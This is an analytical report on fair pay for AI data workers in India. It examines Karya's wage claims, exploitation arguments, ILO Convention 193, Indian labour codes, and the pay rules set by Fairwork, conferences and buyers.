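Karya's best-known claim is that it pays 20 times the minimum wage. TIME reported in 2023 that a Karya worker named Chandrika earned about $5 an hour by reading Kannada aloud, "nearly 20 times the Indian minimum". She received 2,570 rupees for about six hours' work, or about 428 rupees an hour. The claim almost certainly comes from comparing that rate with the advisory floor of 176 rupees a day. Over an eight-hour day, the floor is 22 rupees an hour, so she earned about 19.5 times as much.

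The arithmetic is right, but the advisory floor is a poor substitute for the minimum wage because states could ignore it and the government had by then left it unchanged for six years. The table below repeats the calculation with other official rates. It converts $5 to 465 rupees at the April 2026 exchange rate and divides each daily rate by eight, as the 2026 wage rules do.

| Official rate | Rupees a day | Rupees an hour | $5 an hour as a multiple |
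|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory floor, since June 2017 | 176 | 22.0 | 21.1 |
| Job guarantee, lowest rate, July 2026 | 300 | 37.5 | 12.4 |
| Job guarantee, Karnataka, July 2026 | 382 | 47.8 | 9.7 |
| Central sphere, lowest rate, April 2026 | 478 | 59.8 | 7.8 |
| Karnataka minimum, rural unskilled, May 2026 | 742 | 92.8 | 5.0 |
| Central sphere, highest rate, April 2026 | 1,098 | 137.3 | 3.4 |

For a villager in Karnataka, the best answer is 5 if the courts uphold the new state rates. Before the increase, it would have been about 8, assuming the 60 per cent rise applied evenly. The highest central rate may be a reasonable comparison for evaluation tasks that need expert knowledge, but it is not a natural one for reading sentences aloud.

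In February 2026, NDTV cited Forbes and repeated the claim as "up to 20 times the local minimum wage". If $5 is worth 465 rupees, this is true only where the local minimum is at most 186 rupees a day. Such places may exist, since some states have set minimums below 176 rupees, but the minimums in Karnataka and Madhya Pradesh are above 186.

Unpaid time and bonuses would both change every multiple in the table. If the $5 covers only time on task and a quarter to a third of a worker's time is unpaid, as in the Mechanical Turk studies, the multiples fall by the same share, and the 5 for rural Karnataka becomes about 3.5. TIME also reported that Chandrika would receive a 50 per cent bonus once Karya had checked her recordings, which would raise the Karnataka multiple from 5 to 7.5 if nothing else changed. On any of these figures, Karya's hourly rate is still several times the legal minimum for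 unskilled work.

The five standards now give the following hourly rates for a villager in Karnataka who evaluates answers for a US buyer:

| Standard | Rupees an hour | US dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of a rural family (2019 committee, adjusted for prices) | 64–69 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Worker's legal minimum (Karnataka, rural unskilled) | 93 | 1.00 |
| Median US data worker's $15, adjusted for purchasing power | 300 | 3.23 |
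| *Karya's advertised rate* | *465* | *5.00* |
| Buyer's minimum (US federal) | 674 | 7.25 |
| Equal pay with the median US data worker | 1,395 | 15.00 |

Karya's rate of $5 an hour is above every standard based on the worker's circumstances and below both standards based on the buyer's. It is therefore fair if fair pay depends on what the worker can buy with it, but not if it depends on what the buyer pays other people for the same work.

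These rates are hourly, so a worker's monthly income also depends on how many hours she works. At $5 an hour, she would need about 30 hours of tasks a month to earn what the committee thought a family needs. Whether she can get that many hours depends on how much work there is and how many people share it.

### Is low pay fair if it beats the alternatives?

Many data workers earn far less than $5. The usual defence is that they choose the work because it is better than anything else on offer. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

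1. The worker is better off with the task than without it.
2. She accepts it freely and knows what she will earn.
3. The deal harms nobody else.
4. The buyer would have done nothing wrong by not hiring her.
5. If it is permissible not to hire someone, it cannot be wrong to hire her on terms that she prefers to not being hired.
6. So the buyer does nothing wrong by paying her little.

Philosophers call a version of step 5 the *nonworseness claim*, a name that comes from Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) shaped the modern debate. Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides consent and benefit, because one side takes an unfair share of the gains. Yet he found it hard to explain how such a deal could be morally worse than no deal. For example, if a company pays Kenyans $2 an hour and its rival hires no Kenyans at all, it seems strange to condemn only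 the company that made some Kenyans better off.

Matt Zwolinski argued in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007) that a worker's choice of a bad job deserves respect, both because it is her decision and because it is good evidence that her other options are worse. Anyone who closes the factory or scares the buyer away removes the option she thought was best. This is a strong argument against banning low-paid data work, but a weaker argument that the pay is fair, because a person can sensibly accept an unfair offer when the alternative is nothing.

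Jeremy Snyder rejects step 5 in *Needs Exploitation* (2008). He starts from the common view that everyone has some duty to help people in need but may choose whom to help. He argues that hiring someone makes this general duty specific, so an employer must give up as much of its gain as is reasonable to help its workers meet their basic needs. The employer's position is roughly like that of a doctor, who may be free to turn a patient away but, once she accepts him, can't give him half a treatment on the grounds that it is better than none.

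Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) gives a counterexample to the same step. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but you will lose your arms whether you save one or two. Most people think you may refuse to save either, but that if you do go in, you must not save just one child when you could save both without any further sacrifice. So an act can be wrong even though it leaves someone better off than a permissible alternative would. The analogy with data work is imperfect, because paying a worker more costs the buyer money. It is strongest for a buyer that could raise pay at very little cost.

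Snyder's view fits a long-term employer better than a platform. A worker may do four minutes of tasks for one buyer and ten for another, and neither can be responsible for her whole living. The natural adaptation is for each buyer to pay a living wage for the minutes it uses and for a share of her unpaid time. His view also gives a buyer some reason to avoid hiring poor people, because hiring them creates the duty. That risk is real for English tasks, which a buyer can send to almost any country or to a model judge (a language model used in place of a person). The risk is smaller for Kannada tasks, as long as the buyer needs Kannada speakers.

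Wertheimer considered a price fair if it matched what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side takes advantage of a special weakness in the other. A buyer that pays very little because it is the only one a village can reach fails this test. But the test gives workers little protection when millions of people can do the same task, because competition among them can push the market price very low.

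The argument also has a factual problem. Step 2 requires the worker to know what she will earn, but a worker who accepts tasks advertised at $6 an hour and ends up with $3.10 has not agreed to work for $3.10. She may carry on once she finds out, but by then she has put unpaid hours into training and tests. Buyers who defend low pay by pointing to workers' choices therefore have good reason to publish effective hourly wages.

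### Does high pay disrupt local economies?

Sama, the outsourcing company that handled ChatGPT work in Kenya, had a different defence. TIME reports that when the BBC asked its founder, the late Leila Janah, about low wages in 2018, she argued that higher pay could disrupt local economies and do more harm than good. Her claim needs several things to be true:

1. Pay far above local rates draws people out of other jobs, or forces other employers to raise wages.
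2. The workers' extra spending pushes up prices, such as rents.
3. People without data work lose from these changes.
4. Their losses are larger than the workers' gains.

Many data workers told TIME that this was a convenient story for companies getting rich from their labour, but it could still be true. The first premise is not absurd. Chandrika was a teacher, and six hours of recordings earned her about as much as a month at her school did after bus fares. If Karya had offered her full-time work at that rate, she would have had good reason to stop teaching, and her pupils might have been worse off. Karya tells its workers that the work is a temporary supplement, which removes most of the temptation to leave other jobs.

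The later premises look much weaker. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) examines what happens when poor villagers get a better alternative to private employers. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh improved how it ran the rural job guarantee and chose at random which areas got the reform first. Earnings of households in the scheme rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gain in income came from outside the scheme, as private employers paid higher wages and hired more people. Landowners earned lower returns on their land. This suggests that higher pay can shift money from local employers to workers without destroying jobs.

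The best evidence on prices comes from an experiment in Kenya, in which a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, reports that prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average, even though the transfers were very large relative to the local economy. Households that received nothing also spent more, partly because local businesses were selling more.

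Neither experiment tested wages at many times the local rate, and cash gifts don't draw teachers away from schools. A data company that hired most of the educated adults in a small town could still cause a shortage of teachers or nurses. But Sama's offices were in places like Nairobi, which has more than four million people, and a few thousand better-paid workers there would hardly affect rents or food prices.

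Policy Circle raises a related worry that small firms in poor districts may under-report hours or hire off the books if India's floor wage is far above what they can pay. This is a reason for caution about a legal minimum that binds every employer, but not about a foreign buyer choosing to pay its own workers more, since local firms can keep paying what they did before unless their workers leave. India may have some room even for higher legal minimums, as ThePrint reports that they are lower relative to average wages than in other developing countries.

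Even if high pay did cause local harm, that would not justify letting the intermediary keep the money. The intermediary could offer more people fewer hours at the same hourly rate, or put the difference into local schools and clinics. Janah's argument is at most a reason to be careful about how the money reaches a community, and it does not support paying some ChatGPT workers less than $2 an hour.

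## Who sets pay rules for data work and who checks them

Governments, rating schemes, academic conferences and AI companies all have rules on what data workers should earn. A law can force a company to pay, but minimum wage laws mostly don't cover contractors. Voluntary rules cover more workers and often set higher pay, but a buyer that ignores them usually loses little.

### The new international treaty

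The main international law on platform work is the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, known as Convention 193. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted it on 12 June 2026.

The Convention covers platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work, online or in person, and covers their workers whether or not they are employees. Human Rights Watch (2026) gives data labelling as an example of such work, so the Convention would normally cover an app that assigns pairwise comparisons. It probably would not cover a plain job board, which carries advertisements without organising the work (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*).

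On pay, a country that ratifies the Convention takes on different duties for different workers:

- For all platform workers, it must make sure that platforms pay whatever they owe on time and in full, minus lawful deductions, and explain the pay and deductions clearly.
- For employees, it must also make sure that pay, excluding tips, reaches the minimum wage, and that workers get their expenses back as national law provides.
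- For everyone else, it must "give consideration" to whether they should have a minimum wage too.

The last duty is weak, since a government that considered a minimum and decided against it would seem to comply. Subasinghe, in *Making Gig Work Pay*, is more hopeful. He points out that governments will have to report their actions to the ILO's experts, and that no earlier ILO convention raised the possibility of a minimum wage for the self-employed. Subasinghe is the legal director of a transport workers' federation, and De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so both have reason to read the text generously.

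The Convention would change little for the worker in the invented week, who earned $3.10 an hour on tasks advertised at $6, if she is self-employed. The platform would have to show her the withdrawal fee, but it could still charge one if national law allowed it, and she would still pay for her own mobile data. The Convention also has no direct rule on the hours she spent searching for tasks. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already count time at the employer's disposal as working time. That argument is easier to make for an annotator waiting in an office for the next batch than for someone at home who refreshes a task list and can stop when she likes.

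The Convention could help more with closed accounts. The Indian worker whom Outlier suspended after about fifteen hours of work could ask for a review if an automated system had made the decision. The review must have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano says this requires a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. The digital-rights site Bot Populi warns that a narrow reading would let someone rubber-stamp the software's decision. A platform whose terms deny pay for rejected work could also argue that it owed the worker nothing.

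The treaty requires governments to make sure that a worker's status depends mainly on how she works and is paid, not just on what her contract calls her. It does not impose any particular status, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains, so genuinely independent contractors can stay independent. Some early reports overstated the treaty's effect. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) says platforms can no longer avoid the minimum wage by classifying workers as independent contractors.

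The Convention also puts no pay duties on a "requestor", meaning a buyer such as an AI laboratory that sends tasks to someone else's platform. It divides responsibility between platforms and "intermediaries", which are firms that stand between the platform and the worker, such as a local agency that recruits people for an app.

Data work often crosses borders, so it matters which country's law applies. The Convention gives preference to the law of the place where the worker is, but it allows for exceptions and for "taking into account the contractual arrangements". De Stefano argues that a platform can't use that phrase to make a villager go to court on another continent over a few dollars, because the treaty separately guarantees easy access to remedies. A platform's lawyers would presumably dispute this reading, and there is little negotiating history to settle the question because the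 two sides' spokespersons agreed on this article in private.

The Convention does not yet bind any country. It takes effect a year after two countries register their ratifications, and apparently none had done so by early December 2026, so the earliest it could take effect is December 2027. Unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister in September, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Even after the Convention takes effect, the ILO cannot enforce it itself, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. ILO members can file complaints that lead to investigations, and workers may be able to sue a platform if their country has ratified the treaty and written it into national law.

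India's government abstained in the vote on the ILO's gig-work convention, while India's employer and worker delegates voted in favour, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. The government had argued that countries needed room to write rules suited to their own labour markets. webindia123's *National disgrace* (2026) reports that the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor attacked the abstention. An Indian gig workers' union objected that the treaty was too weak and left governments too much discretion, according to Counterview's *'Warning, not a victory'* (2026). The union has a point on pay, since ratifying the treaty would not by itself give a self-employed data worker a minimum wage.

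### Employee, gig worker or neither?

Until then, an Indian data worker's legal rights depend on her status under national law. People who work in an outsourcing firm's offices are normally employees, but a villager who does tasks on her own phone is harder to classify.

A data worker who is an employee has a right to the minimum wage. India's new wage code came into force on 21 November 2025 and extended minimum wages to every employee, where the old law covered only listed occupations, according to Taxmann's *Code on Wages 2019* (2026). Under section 12 of the code, if the government has fixed only a minimum time rate for an employee on piece work, the employer must pay at least that rate. An employer who underpays risks a fine of up to 50,000 rupees (about $540) for a first offence. The worker can also claim the shortfall, plus compensation of up to ten times that amount.

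According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary, *The Code on Wages, 2019*, the code defines an employee as someone whom an establishment employs on wages to do almost any kind of work, including skilled, technical and clerical work. Comparing chatbot answers easily fits that description, but it is less clear whether an establishment employs the people who do it.

In *Silver Jubilee Tailoring House* (1973), India's Supreme Court held that tailors who sewed for a shop at piece rates were its employees, even though they came and went as they liked, could work for other shops and sometimes took cloth home. The court relied partly on the shop's power to reject their stitching and make them redo it. A data platform has much the same power when it sets instructions and rejects work that doesn't follow them, and it can usually close a worker's account as well. But the tailors mostly worked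 in the shop and on its machines, whereas a phone worker uses her own phone at home and may do only a few days of tasks a year.

A court could rule either way on whether a data worker is an employee, and Policy Circle notes that India has no satisfactory national test for when a platform's control amounts to employment. The platform's own classification of the worker will probably stand unless the worker sues, and few people would sue over a few hundred rupees.

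A data worker in India who is classed as a gig worker has no minimum wage. India's social security code defines gig workers as people who earn outside the traditional employment relationship, and platform workers as those who do so through an app or website, according to the government's press office, PIB. The definition gives no test for whether someone is outside that relationship. A gig worker may be able to claim support from welfare schemes, such as accident insurance or maternity benefits. KPMG reports that under the rules of May 2026 she can register from the age of 16, but qualifies only after working at least 90 days in the previous financial year for one company, or 120 days across several. Someone who gets two weeks of recording work a year would fall far short of both thresholds.

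*Aggregators*, the companies that run the platforms, are meant to fund part of these schemes. They are to contribute 1 to 2 per cent of turnover, capped at 5 per cent of what they pay gig workers, according to Free Press Journal's *Labour policy update*. If an aggregator has a turnover of 10 million rupees and pays its gig workers 3 million, 2 per cent of turnover would be 200,000 rupees, but the cap limits the contribution to 150,000. The money goes into a government fund, so it does not raise anyone's hourly wage. Aggregators also only have to contribute from a date that the government announces, according to the statute's text on LawGist.

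Some data platforms may not count as aggregators. The code defines an aggregator as a digital intermediary or marketplace for buyers and sellers of services, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *The Code on Social Security, 2020*. Mechanical Turk fits that definition well, since buyers post tasks there and workers take them. An organisation that pays villagers to record sentences, checks the recordings and sells the finished dataset under its own name looks more like a manufacturer. Its workers might do platform work in the ordinary sense and still have no aggregator to register them or pay into the fund.

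Such a worker might legally be neither an employee nor a gig worker. The social security code has a separate category of *home-based workers*, who produce goods or services for someone else at home or in another place of their choice. Legislators had people like embroiderers and cigarette rollers in mind, but phone-based data work is organised in much the same way, with piece rates, work at home and someone who inspects the result. Home-based workers can qualify for welfare schemes too, but the category has no wage floor of its own.

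### State laws on gig work

Five Indian states now have their own gig-worker laws. According to Policy Circle, Rajasthan passed the first in 2023, Karnataka and Bihar followed in 2025, and Jharkhand and Telangana came after them. The laws mainly set up registration, welfare boards and grievance procedures, and most let the platforms set pay.

Karnataka's law matters most for Karya, which has its headquarters there. It covers piece-rate work that people get through a platform, which seems to include microtasks, but only in listed services. These include ride-hailing, food delivery, professional services, and content and media. Data work isn't named. A lawyer could argue that reading sentences aloud for a speech dataset is a content service, or that a nurse who rates medical answers provides a professional one, but drawing boxes around cars in images is harder to fit under either heading.

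Jharkhand's law comes closest to a wage floor for gig workers because it provides for minimum pay based on the time and distance a task involves. This formula suits deliveries better than data tasks. A government that wanted to cover data work could base the minimum on time alone, but it would then have to decide how long a comparison task takes and who measures it.

### Fairwork's ten thresholds

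The most detailed rules on data workers' pay come from Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB research centre in Berlin. It rates companies on five principles, awarding one point for meeting the basic threshold on each and another for meeting the higher one.

| Principle | Basic threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage | At least the local living wage |
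| Conditions | Safe work | Paid leave and a safety net |
| Contracts | Decent contracts | Secure and continuous work |
| Management | Fair treatment and due process | Clear systems for data, explanations and appeals |
| Representation | Freedom to organise and speak up | Democratic governance or collective bargaining |

The pay thresholds apply to contractors as well as employees, so a company can't avoid them by reclassifying its workers. They also address most of the ways a seemingly fair price can result in a poor wage. Pay must meet the minimum after subtracting costs such as internet access and software. A platform that pays by the piece must give workers a time estimate before they accept a task, base it on how long previous workers took, and set the price to match. Platforms must also pay workers for time spent on any assessment required to join a project.

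In the invented week, the worker made $3.10 an hour counting all her unpaid hours, about three times the legal minimum for unskilled work in rural Karnataka. The platform would still miss the basic threshold because it paid nothing for her half-hour qualification test.

Fairwork is less strict about time spent searching for tasks. At the basic level, a platform only has to take reasonable steps to keep unpaid searching from becoming excessive. At the higher level, pay must not consistently fall below the living wage when searching and waiting count as working time. Where task times vary a lot, the guidance calls for estimates that reflect a "typical" worker. A platform could read that as the median time, which is usually lower than the mean.

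Fairwork's threshold for secure and continuous work requires that people on long projects have reasonable assurance that the work will continue. This creates a different problem for organisations that try to spread income widely. An intermediary that gives a thousand villagers two weeks of well-paid work each deliberately avoids offering continuous work. It could still meet the threshold if all its projects were short, but workers who want a steady income may prefer a different arrangement.

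A company that falls short of Fairwork's standards loses a point and perhaps some business. In Fairwork's 2025 ratings of online work platforms, only 4 of 16 showed that workers earned at least the local minimum wage after costs. The other 12 may not all have paid less, because Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks enough evidence. That evidence is hard to produce for a platform with workers in a hundred countries, and some platforms may not have tried. But each platform knows what it paid and can measure how long people spent on tasks, so it can work out whether they earned the minimum wage much more easily than its workers can.

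### What conferences ask of researchers

Academic researchers also buy a lot of data work, and the conferences that publish their papers have rules about pay. The AI conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper. The guidelines in the 2025 checklist tell authors to pay at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector", but the conference's code of ethics refers to the minimum rate in the region where the work takes place.

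ACL, the main association for research on language technology, uses a checklist to ask authors how they recruited and paid participants, and whether the payment was adequate given the participants' circumstances, such as country of residence. The checklist does not set a minimum pay rate.

Suppose a US laboratory hires people in rural Maharashtra, a state in western India, to compare answers in Marathi. If the laboratory is the data collector, the NeurIPS checklist requires $7.25 an hour, or about 24 cents for a two-minute comparison. The conference's code of ethics requires only the local minimum wage. Maharashtra sets its own rates, but if India's lowest central-sphere rate of 478 rupees a day applied, the minimum would be about 64 US cents an hour, or 2 cents per comparison, roughly one-eleventh of what the checklist requires.

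The laboratory could narrow the gap by hiring an Indian intermediary and calling it the data collector. It could also argue that the villager is the collector, since she records the judgements. The term still most naturally refers to the research team, but NeurIPS could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

Under the ACL checklist, the same laboratory could explain a rate of $1 an hour as above the state minimum, or a rate of $5 as several times what the work would earn locally. Reviewers from California and Pune might disagree about whether $1 is adequate, and they couldn't use the checklist to settle it. Its advantage is that authors have to think about the people they are paying, whereas with a fixed US rate they mostly think about their budget.

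Neither conference checks what workers received. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. Reviewers see only the authors' reported estimate. A conference could ask for the median and the lowest tenth of measured task times, which most platforms already record, and for how much unpaid testing each worker did.

### Buyers' own rules

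Some companies have accepted a higher standard than the law requires. In 2022 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published guidelines for buying *data enrichment*, its term for labelling and evaluation work. It tested them with Google DeepMind. Under the guidelines, buyers should pay everyone above the living wage where the worker lives, run a pilot before the main job, write and test their instructions, and give workers a way to ask questions.

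Clear instructions should lead to fewer rejected answers. But a buyer can choose a low estimate of the living wage. The guidelines are also voluntary, and the Partnership doesn't fine or expel a member for paying too little.

Laboratories can make such principles binding by writing them into contracts with their suppliers. In its system card for Claude 4 (2025), Anthropic wrote that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay, and that its services agreement sets standards for workers' wellbeing. But the system card gives no hourly figure, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic counts as fair. The workers are also not parties to the agreement, so Anthropic decides whether to act if a platform breaks it.

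The usual penalty for underpayment is to end the contract, which can hurt the workers it is meant to protect. Appen's workers on the Google project needed higher pay, and losing the project did not help them. A buyer that finds underpayment could instead keep buying from the supplier on stricter terms and require it to pay workers the shortfall.

### Why buyers seldom publish wages

Nearly all these rules depend on information that buyers and intermediaries keep to themselves. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere started in 2023, scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The first edition included criteria on whether developers reported using human labour, where the workers lived and what they earned. The ten developers assessed met an average of 17 per cent of the criteria on data labour. The average score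 across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a change in the criteria.

The index measures disclosure, which is sensible for a transparency index, but a high score is not evidence of good pay. A developer that disclosed paying $1 an hour would score better on wages than one that paid $20 and did not disclose it.

Intermediaries often set the wages for data work, and the buyer knows only the total price. Buyers can give this as one reason for keeping wages private, but those large enough to demand detailed quality reports can also demand a wage report.

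Commercial secrecy is a better reason not to publish pay figures. A rival that learned how much a laboratory paid for Marathi medical evaluations could work out which products the laboratory was planning. Convention 193 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and the pay statements it requires go to individual workers, not the public. But a laboratory could combine its projects and publish one set of figures per country, and a rival could learn very little from them. Bot Populi similarly argues that totals and patterns, such as how often a platform closes accounts, can reveal a lot about the software that manages platform workers without exposing how it works.

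Published wages might also help buyers more than workers. A laboratory paying $6 an hour in India might cut its rate if it learned that its rivals paid $4. Economists have found similar effects in other markets where competitors can see each other's prices. But workers already share rates on Reddit and in chat groups, and intermediaries that work for several laboratories know a good deal about what each one pays. Newcomers deciding whether to spend a week on training and tests know the least.

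An average wage can hide very low pay. If half of an intermediary's workers earn $9 an hour and half earn $1, the average is a respectable $5. A useful report would give the median effective hourly wage in each country, the wage that nine in ten workers exceed, and the share of hours that went unpaid. Someone other than the intermediary would also have to ask a random sample of workers whether the figures match what reached their bank accounts.

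## Karya and paid phone work in rural India

Karya publishes the total wages it has paid and the number of people it has signed up, which few intermediaries do. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much a typical worker has earned at its hourly rate. The organisation began in 2017 as a project at Microsoft's research lab in India. Researchers there and elsewhere had already spent years trying to bring online work to poor Indians and had met many of the problems Karya later faced.

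### Earlier attempts

In 2010 about a third of the workers on Mechanical Turk lived in India, but few of them were poor. Khanna, Ratan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating and Improving the Usability of Mechanical Turk for Low-Income Workers*, surveyed 200 of them. Close to 80 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 92 per cent had a computer and internet at home. Less than 3 per cent came from the group the researchers hoped to reach, which included drivers, cleaners and security guards who had 10 to 12 years of schooling and earned less than $1,700 a year.

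To see what kept such people out, the researchers watched seven of them try the site. Some lost their work by pressing the backspace key, and others did a task without first clicking to accept it, so they could not have been paid for it. One man failed to recognise a Western-style kitchen because it had no vegetables or gas stove.

The researchers then asked 49 low-income people in Bangalore to draw a box around the lamp in each of 20 photographs, without any help. Nobody got any of the photographs right on the original site, and a word-for-word translation into Kannada made no difference. A Kannada video explaining the original site raised the average score to 40 per cent. A simpler page with illustrated instructions in plain Kannada raised it to 66 per cent. Most people could therefore do the task when it was clearly explained, although it was not trivial, and one of the researchers mistakenly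 drew a box around a vacuum cleaner.

The pay was a bigger problem, because buyers typically offered $0.05 for 20 photographs. Eight people got at least 75 per cent right, which Khanna and colleagues assumed a buyer would accept. At their median speed, they would have made $0.41 an hour, about half of what the employed participants earned in their normal jobs, and an hour in an internet café would have cost them at least $0.22. These were first attempts, so people would probably have got faster, but the work would still have had to pay several times more to be attractive.

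Working by phone spared people the cost of an internet café. *mClerk* (Gupta, Thies and colleagues, 2012) sent pictures of handwritten Kannada words to basic phones by text message. The worker typed the word in Latin letters and texted it back. Software converted the reply into Kannada script and accepted it once two people's answers matched. Each correct answer earned half a rupee, about one US cent, in phone credit.

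The researchers recruited ten people, and referrals brought the number to 239 in five weeks. The group digitised more than 25,000 words with 90.1 per cent accuracy, compared with about 97 per cent for two professional services. When the researchers cut the rate to 0.2 rupees, the number of active users fell by 53 per cent within a day, even though they had added prizes.

mClerk's users worked so fast that the researchers ran out of school notebooks to digitise and had to switch to a standard set of handwriting samples. Although users referred people with different incomes and occupations, 85 per cent of the 221 users in the first three weeks were men. The 221 users received a total of 23,140 rupees, an average of about $2.30 each.

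MobileWorks, a start-up that also sent small transcription tasks to phones, expected people to do the work in spare moments. One of its founders said in Xconomy's *Can Crowdsourcing Make a Dent in Unemployment?* (2011) that the company had planned to limit people to two or three hours a day. It dropped the plan after finding that people were working for eight to ten hours at a stretch. Many were women who could not take a job outside the home, and they argued that they needed the money.

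### The studies behind Karya

By the late 2010s, cheap smartphones had made it possible to build an app with large buttons and instructions in local languages. Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, tested one with people in rural India who were fairly new to digital devices. The participants typed out Hindi and Marathi words from pictures of handwriting. *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020) reports that they were more accurate than traditional digitisation firms, at a similar cost. The mClerk users had been less accurate than the professionals, partly because the software that turned Latin letters back into Kannada introduced errors.

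Abraham and colleagues extended the app to speech, which became Karya's main business. They recruited three groups of 12 Marathi speakers:

- residents of Amale, a tribal village without a mobile signal
- residents of a slum in the city of Kolhapur, where most families had a member with leprosy
- women studying engineering in Mumbai, because researchers usually hire students for such work

Everyone in the first two groups came from a household below the official poverty line, and none of them owned a smartphone, so the researchers lent them cheap ones. In Amale, the researchers spent an hour explaining the app, left, and came back two weeks later to collect the recordings. The participants read sentences from children's stories aloud, listened to each recording, and recorded it again if they had made a mistake.

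Each participant received 3,000 rupees (about $45) for 3,000 sentences. The researchers estimated that two weeks of full-time work at government rates would have paid 2,814 rupees. They did not report how long the participants worked, so the hourly wage is unknown. The finished audio comes to about three hours per person, but listening and re-recording must have taken much more time.

To judge quality, the researchers measured how often speech software could match a recording to its sentence. At first it matched slightly more of the students' recordings. The researchers then trained the software on part of the new data and tested it on the rest:

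| Group | Matched before training | Matched after training |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Urban poor | 65.1% | 76.9% |
| Rural poor | 63.9% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that poor villagers can record usable speech after an hour's introduction, but weaker evidence that their recordings are better than students'. The software was probably trained on recordings of the same 12 villagers, so some of its improvement may have come from adapting to their particular voices.

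The students also enjoyed the work less. Many called it boring, but nobody in the village or the slum did. Villagers helped each other and sat together, taking turns at the same sentence. One older woman in Amale had missed reading so much that she used to pick up the scraps of newspaper that traders wrapped samosas in.

### From sign-up to payment

Manu Chopra and Vivek Seshadri, who had both worked on these studies, turned the project into an independent organisation with Safiya Husain. TIME dates this to 2021, but Chopra gave the date as November 2022 in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), so the separation may have happened in stages. Microsoft provided a grant but holds no shares. The platform's software is open source, according to Microsoft Research India's *Digital Labor*.

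In an early pilot, the team posted a message in a village WhatsApp group, offering work to the first 100 people who signed up. All 100 were men, and most had the same surname, because someone from a dominant caste had seen the message and called his relatives. The team had sent it in the middle of the day, when women and poorer villagers were less likely to have a phone with them. The men who signed up also had low incomes, and Chopra did not object to employing them, but a speech dataset from one extended family does not represent well how people across a region talk.

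Karya responded by recruiting through local nonprofits, and by 2023 it had more than 200 in its network. The nonprofits give access codes to people who meet Karya's requirements on income and diversity. Karya ties some codes to gender so that at least 60 per cent of workers are women. Recruiting this way is slower than open sign-up, and it gives nonprofit staff power over who gets well-paid work.

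By March 2025 Karya had also opened referrals in the app. Chopra said they were going well because "every person refers 50 people", a rate that no village could sustain for long. Referrals are a cheap way to recruit, but they spread through the same family and caste networks that filled the WhatsApp pilot, and mClerk's referrals reached mostly men. Karya's rule on women can correct for gender, but caste and income are harder to check on an app.

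According to the DRK Foundation, one of Karya's funders, a worker with a code downloads the app and sees tasks that match her skills on a screen resembling a WhatsApp chat. For a speech task, she reads a sentence aloud and sends the recording. Karya checks it and pays her through mobile banking. TIME reported that the base pay arrived within hours and that a 50 per cent accuracy bonus followed once Karya had validated the recordings. This rewards careful work without making her wait for all her money. It is not clear whether she keeps the base pay for a recording that fails the check.

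The workers TIME met in Karnataka had each done 1,287 tasks in about six hours. Chandrika earned 2,570 rupees before the bonus, almost exactly 2 rupees per task, which is consistent with a piece rate. At that rate, a worker would have had to finish one recording every 17 seconds to earn the advertised $5 an hour. Someone who needed 30 seconds would have made about 240 rupees an hour, or just under $3 at the time. In 2025 Chopra said the starting rate was a little over 450 rupees an hour and that more complex work paid up to about twice that.

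### The $1,500 cap

Karya originally capped each person's earnings through the app at the equivalent of $1,500, roughly the average annual income in India, after which the worker was supposed to make way for someone else. Seshadri told Jamali (2023), in *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with "ethical data"*, that this was gig work "and we want to keep it that way", because Karya's mission was to create routes out of poverty, not to employ people in data work. Workers who reached a milestone would move on to two planned programmes, Karya Learn and Karya Grow.

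A cap on earnings can be fair when work is scarce, because someone who has already earned $1,500 gives up her place to a neighbour who has earned nothing. But it also removes people just as they have become good at the work, which matters much more for judging a chatbot's medical advice than for reading aloud.

As of 2023, none of Karya's 30,000 workers had reached the cap. At $5 an hour, a worker would need 300 hours of tasks to reach it. With bonuses included, it would take about 32 projects the size of the one in Karnataka.

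Karya's earnings cap probably no longer applies, at least in its old form. Its website features a woman in Andhra Pradesh who has earned $2,762 working in Telugu. The site also says that continuous access to work and progress to higher-value tasks, rather than education, set its top 1 per cent of earners apart. Karya Learn prepares people for harder and better-paid AI work. In 2023 successful workers were supposed to leave, but they can now stay and move up. MobileWorks dropped its daily limit for a similar reason, because the people who benefited most were those who wanted to do a lot of work.

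### Nonprofit structure and grants

A nonprofit registered in the United States controls two Indian organisations, one nonprofit and one for-profit. The for-profit sells data to clients and must donate any profit to the Indian nonprofit. Chopra told TIME that Karya needs both because Indian law prevents nonprofits from earning more than 20 per cent of their income from the market.

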